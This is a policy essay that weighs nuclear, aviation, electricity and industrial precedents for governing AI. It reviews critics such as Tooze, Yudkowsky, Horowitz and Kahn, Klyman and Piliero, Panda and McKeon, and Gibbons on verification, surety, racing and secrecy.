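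A new technology doesn't need wholly new rules. When governments wrote the first general treaty on aviation in 1919, they borrowed from the law of the sea after considering what each rule was for. They gave every aircraft a nationality, as ships have, and adopted ships' lights, which is why aircraft still carry a red light on the left and a green one on the right. But they rejected the freedom of the high seas as a model for the sky, because a foreign aircraft could fly over a country's cities and photograph or bomb them. Instead, they gave each state control of its own airspace.

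*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) treats nuclear history in much the same way. It calls the analogy "troubled" but says it gives useful guidance in some areas, including verification.

### If nothing like AI has happened before

People who say that AI is like nothing before can predict almost anything about it, from abundance to extinction, without explaining why similar predictions about earlier technologies failed. But if AI really has no precedent, they should be less sure of both kinds of prediction.

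The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, makes the best case for treating AI as radically new. He observes that people in uncertain times tend to choose historical comparisons that end well, such as the defeat of fascism or governments' management of the nuclear arms race. The happy ending is more consoling because they rarely state it, and Tooze doubts that they would bring up these stories so lightly if they ended in nightmares.

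Tooze is describing a selection effect, and nuclear history is especially prone to it because a war that killed everyone would have left no historians. But the story is reassuring only to someone who starts from the outcome. Nobody aboard the submarine B-59 in 1962 knew that governments would manage the arms race, and Kluth uses images from the same period to make his readers more worried about AI. Tooze gives a good reason to distrust the happy ending, but it is still worth reading about how people behaved before they knew how the story would end.

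In a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Tooze adds that the kind of catastrophe now discussed in Silicon Valley entered the nuclear arms race only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. That is nearly right. Physicists in 1942 worried about igniting the atmosphere, but they soon ruled it out, and for most of the Manhattan Project they were building a weapon that could destroy a city but not the world. The better precedent for extinction risk therefore comes after the Manhattan Project.

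A longer history may not make forecasts of extinction much more reliable. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-term questions) to estimate the chance that various dangers would cause human extinction by 2100. For AI, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists. For nuclear weapons, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%. The groups differed by a factor of about eight on AI and about seven on nuclear weapons, even though people had been studying nuclear weapons for 77 years. Neither kind of extinction has happened, so there is no direct record to check either forecast against.

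The novelty of AI can't support a confident forecast about it, but comparing AI to the bomb doesn't supply the record such a forecast would need. Precedents are more useful for smaller claims. For example, a company that says it can keep a dangerous ability to itself for five years has to explain why open models have recently caught up within months.

### Differences that make AI harder to control

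Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once listed seventeen reasons why he thinks artificial general intelligence is a far more serious danger than nuclear weapons. Several are about the technology. Nuclear weapons aren't smarter than humanity, they don't copy or improve themselves, and their factories are fairly easy to spot. Making one warhead doesn't let its owner immediately deploy 100,000 more. Others are about people. Politicians take nuclear weapons seriously, countries have plans for dealing with them, and dozens of investor-backed companies aren't competing to build bigger ones.

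Some of these contrasts are better established than others. The ease of copying AI and the number of private developers are facts today, whereas superhuman intelligence and unaided self-improvement are predictions that many of Yudkowsky's opponents reject. Yudkowsky also somewhat overstates how well bomb designers can calculate a weapon's power before setting it off, since Castle Bravo was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. His claim that a full nuclear war could hardly start unless a human decided to start it is better supported, because it fits the record of false alarms.

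Yudkowsky stresses the differences as much as any critic, but he doesn't use them to excuse inaction. He has called for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful models. LaRoche and Panda make a milder argument of the same kind in *Foreign Affairs*. They think the differences make AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons, and that the world can't wait for an AI disaster to create the political will.

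Whether "harder to control" means "more urgent" depends on what makes control hard. If the difficulty is that precautions are less effective, that alone can be a reason to give up on them. Suppose an accident would cost 1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 100. A precaution that cuts the chance to 5% is worth 50. If AI is so hard to control that the same precaution cuts the chance only to 9%, the precaution is worth 10, and a government with limited money might reasonably spend it on something else.

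The result changes if the difficulty grows with time. Suppose the precaution would cut the chance to 5% if a government acted before the model's release, but only to 9% once anyone could download the weights. Waiting then adds 40 to the expected loss, even though the accident is no more likely than before. Copying makes delay harmful in this way, and so does the slow growth of expertise inside governments. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the Manhattan Project and AI "polar opposites" because the American government started and oversaw the first and understood the science involved. If officials don't understand AI as well, they need to start learning before an emergency. These differences are reasons to act early, though they don't show which measure would work.

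### Electricity and the Industrial Revolution

People who reject the nuclear comparison usually offer another one. Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to electricity and the combustion engine. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares it to the technologies of the industrial revolutions in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it first. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many mechanical engineers, who carried new methods of making machinery from one industry to another.

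If AI is similar, a government that gives up safety to be first may be pursuing the wrong goal. Sebastian Mallaby, in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, also thinks the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work. But he then draws on nuclear history to suggest that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising, since the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while no other country had any.

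Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business scholar at Tufts University, argued for the opposite choice in *Foreign Policy* that March. He objected to reflexively comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution or electrification. He wanted people to consider it alongside nuclear weapons because both carry risks to whole systems, require coordination, and had early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

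Financial speculation is a weak reason to compare AI with nuclear weapons rather than with other technologies. Uranium shares boomed in the 1950s, but British investors lost far more on railways in the 1840s, as did American investors on electricity companies after 1929. Inadequate institutions are also common to most new technologies. Chakravorti is more convincing on brinkmanship and coordination. Railway companies could ruin each other without threatening the survival of other countries, whereas two governments that fear each other's AI may take risks that endanger everyone.

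The comparison with electricity has to meet the same standard as the nuclear one. People often use it to argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly. Commercial power stations opened in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power driving American factory machinery. By 1920 they supplied more than half. A typical factory had one steam engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with a single electric motor saved little. Owners gained much more by giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the floor, but this often meant waiting until they needed a new building.

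Firms may have to reorganise to profit from AI, as they did with electricity, so electricity could be a good guide to how quickly productivity rises. But it is a poor guide to how soon misuse will do harm, because someone who uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software doesn't have to rebuild a factory or retrain a workforce. That harm could arrive long before most of the economic gains.

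Industrial safety also developed through repeated accidents. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,000 people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one, with licences and regular inspections, in 1852. Legislators could learn this way because each explosion killed only the people on or near one boat. The same method would suit many uses of AI, such as software that assesses loans, but not a system whose first serious failure might spread around the world. People disagree about whether such a system is coming, and a comparison with steam can't settle the question.

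Industrial history is not especially comforting either, and people who compare AI to the steam engine instead of the bomb in order to sound calmer leave out much of it. The Atlantic Council points out that the Industrial Revolution brought mass politics, mass warfare and eventually two world wars, and warns that leaders have far less time to adapt to AI.

### What the critics ask for

The charge of inaction is easiest to test by looking at what the critics recommend.

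| Critics | Precedents they use | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Regulation of drugs, aviation and telecommunications; the law of the sea | AI standards for each field, set mostly through existing institutions |
| Klyman and Piliero | Agreements on hacking, naval incidents and outer space; rules for dangerous biological research | Limits on how states use AI, notice of incidents and large training runs, risk assessments before release |
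| LaRoche and Panda | Nuclear verification, used selectively | Governance at home first, and technical work on verification now |
| Gibbons | Nuclear custody and control, as a standard | Oversight of every developer, safer testing, delayed releases |

None of these critics recommends doing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn are the most open to the charge, because they leave most of the work to existing bodies. Yet one regulator they use as a model, the American Food and Drug Administration, keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine had killed about 100 people. Similar rules for AI models would be much stricter than the voluntary reviews that American developers face today.

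Horowitz and Kahn's essay is weaker on the most dangerous systems. In June 2025 they said it was still uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They added that more physics PhDs would also help countries get such weapons, and that "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". But governments sometimes do restrict them. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised training of Iranians that would contribute to Iran's nuclear programme. Horowitz and Kahn have a plan for most uses of AI, but they say little about a model that is dangerous in every field at once.

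Klyman and Piliero are more specific. They want the United States and China to agree to limit the use of AI in influence operations, as Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through hacking. A 1972 agreement required the American and Soviet navies to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar warnings about AI incidents and the start of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is close to the first of these. They also want governments to take responsibility for their companies' actions, as the Outer Space Treaty requires, and developers to assess risks in secure facilities before a release, as some biologists do before making a pathogen more dangerous.

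These alternatives have the same sorts of weakness that critics find in the nuclear precedent, so a critic who rejects the NPT for being slow and incomplete can't consistently prefer them. American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking pledge by 2018. Negotiators began work on the law of the sea treaty in 1973, and it didn't come into force until 1994. The United States has never ratified it, and China rejected a ruling against it under the treaty in 2016. Two of the alternatives are also part of nuclear history. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the American and Soviet navies signed their agreement at the same Moscow summit where Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit their missiles.

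Klyman and Piliero have a better reason for their choice. Several of these agreements restrict what states do with a technology instead of trying to keep it from them. That approach suits AI, which is easy to copy, but a promise between governments doesn't bind a criminal who has downloaded the model.

Panda and McKeon focus on how to verify an agreement, and they distinguish two jobs that they think AI researchers often confuse. The IAEA looks inside a state to see whether anyone has diverted civilian material to weapons. Arms control inspectors check whether rival states are keeping an agreement with each other. The IAEA doesn't count American or Russian warheads, so even a perfect copy of it wouldn't show Washington and Beijing how to check each other's most advanced AI projects.

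They also think that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and that people should do the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely. The history of the test ban supports them. An international group of scientists began designing a network to detect underground tests in 1976, when a complete ban was still far off, and governments already had much of the method when they negotiated one in the 1990s. By this standard, a critic of the nuclear analogy who starts working on AI verification now is doing more than a supporter who only calls for a treaty.

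### Gibbons on the Manhattan Project mindset

The charge of excusing inaction is hardest to apply to an essay by Gibbons, a political scientist who works on nuclear non-proliferation. In the essay, published in War on the Rocks in September 2026, she examined three parts of the comparison that she thought others had neglected: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She wants to give the American government space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

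Gibbons begins with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. An aide follows the president with a briefcase, the "football", and the president carries a card, the "biscuit", that proves the order is genuine. Gibbons thinks the comparison with AI is helpful because it highlights the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The heads of AI companies raise similar worries. She cites a *New Yorker* profile in which a former colleague of Sam Altman doubts that he should have "his finger on the button". Dario Amodei, who heads an AI company himself, argued in June for giving the government power to stop the release of risky models.

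Gibbons argues that the comparison breaks down because a president answers to voters, Congress and the law, while an AI executive answers to investors. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because a president could order a launch and missiles could reach their targets within about an hour, while Congress needs weeks to impeach anyone. Gibbons acknowledges doubts about how well the checks work in practice. Releasing an AI model takes much longer than launching a missile, and the company usually spends weeks testing it. An outside body would have time to examine the decision and refuse, so the check Gibbons wants would be more practical for AI than for nuclear weapons.

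Her second subject is what the Pentagon calls surety, meaning that nuclear weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. But AI companies depend on spreading their product quickly. Gibbons credits them with modest precautions, such as letting trusted organisations use Anthropic's Mythos first so they could repair weaknesses. She notes that restraint can also hurt a company. When Anthropic refused to give way over autonomous weapons and surveillance, it lost its Defense Department contract, and the department called it a "supply chain risk", a label that courts have since called unlawful.

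She concludes that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts claim, developers should hold them to the same standard of surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts this is possible. She cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of how hard it would be. In the near term, she wants companies to test models in more secure environments. Beyond that, protecting the public may require delaying releases and strictly limiting models that improve themselves. She wants rules that apply to every developer because she doesn't think goodwill is enough.

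She argues in the title of her essay that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, but she also uses nuclear practice as the standard that AI companies fail to meet. These positions are consistent, because she rejects the inference that the United States should run another Manhattan Project but accepts that dangerous technology needs close control. Her standard does need some adjustment, though. An army can keep every warhead under guard in a bunker and still deter its enemies, but a model that nobody outside the company may use brings in no revenue and cures nobody. It is therefore reasonable to demand full nuclear surety for a model still being tested, but demanding it for a released model amounts to opposing the release.

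Gibbons opens her discussion of the Manhattan Project with Albert Einstein, who late in life called signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret. The letter's warning about Germany shows how someone can use a nuclear danger to argue for going faster.

### Racing, secrecy and power

Critics can reply that the nuclear comparison itself excuses bad policy. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a US Department of Energy post: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." Tooze sees why the comparison appeals. The original project put brilliant scientists to work in a war against fascism, so an official who mentions it can sound both urgent and reassuring. An essay in Common Dreams and ZNetwork urges people to give up the "illusion that safety lies in outpacing our rivals".

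A defender of the comparison can reply that these officials have misread the history. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), among others, describes the American fear of a Nazi bomb as mistaken. The reply is correct, but the misreading will be hard to dispel. The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb in about three years, while the Baruch Plan produced nothing, so an official who looks through nuclear history for a success to imitate will find the race to build the bomb before the efforts at restraint.

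Secrecy is a second risk. The essay in ZNetwork argues that the secrecy of the Manhattan Project bred fear and undermined democratic institutions. This continued after the war. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how such a bomb works, and gave up only after other publications had printed similar information. AI companies have good reasons to guard their model weights, but not to hide their accidents. Nuclear governments concealed their accidents as well as their designs, and anyone who copies their security rules could easily end up concealing accidents too.

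The comparison can also help concentrate power. The US president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. He took that power from his generals, and presidents have kept it ever since. A single government AI project might give a future president something similar. Strict licensing could instead concentrate power in companies, by protecting those that already have licences. Tooze reports that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk, people immediately suspected them of spreading fear to secure a fragile monopoly. This suspicion has a nuclear precedent, since Tooze also recalls that private contractors received a large part of the $5.5 trillion that the United States spent on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996,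 and that they worked hard to keep Washington alarmed.

Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* warns of another danger, that people who plan for catastrophe may come to find it acceptable. In 1960 the RAND strategist Herman Kahn calculated that a nuclear war might kill as many as 160 million Americans, and assured his readers that most survivors and their descendants could still lead "normal and happy lives". The essay calls today's AI developers "the Herman Kahns of our time". The comparison is unfair to developers who have asked for limits, but the warning is reasonable when applied to estimates of extinction risk, which can start to sound like ordinary business risks.

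These abuses don't show that any particular nuclear comparison is false, just as a critic's bad motive wouldn't erase a difference between the two technologies, but they do affect how much harm a careless comparison can do. In American politics in 2026, opponents of AI rules have often appealed to fear of China, as Trump did when he postponed reviews of new models. That fear doesn't depend on a nuclear comparison, but the Energy Department's promise to win the next Manhattan Project appeals to it directly.
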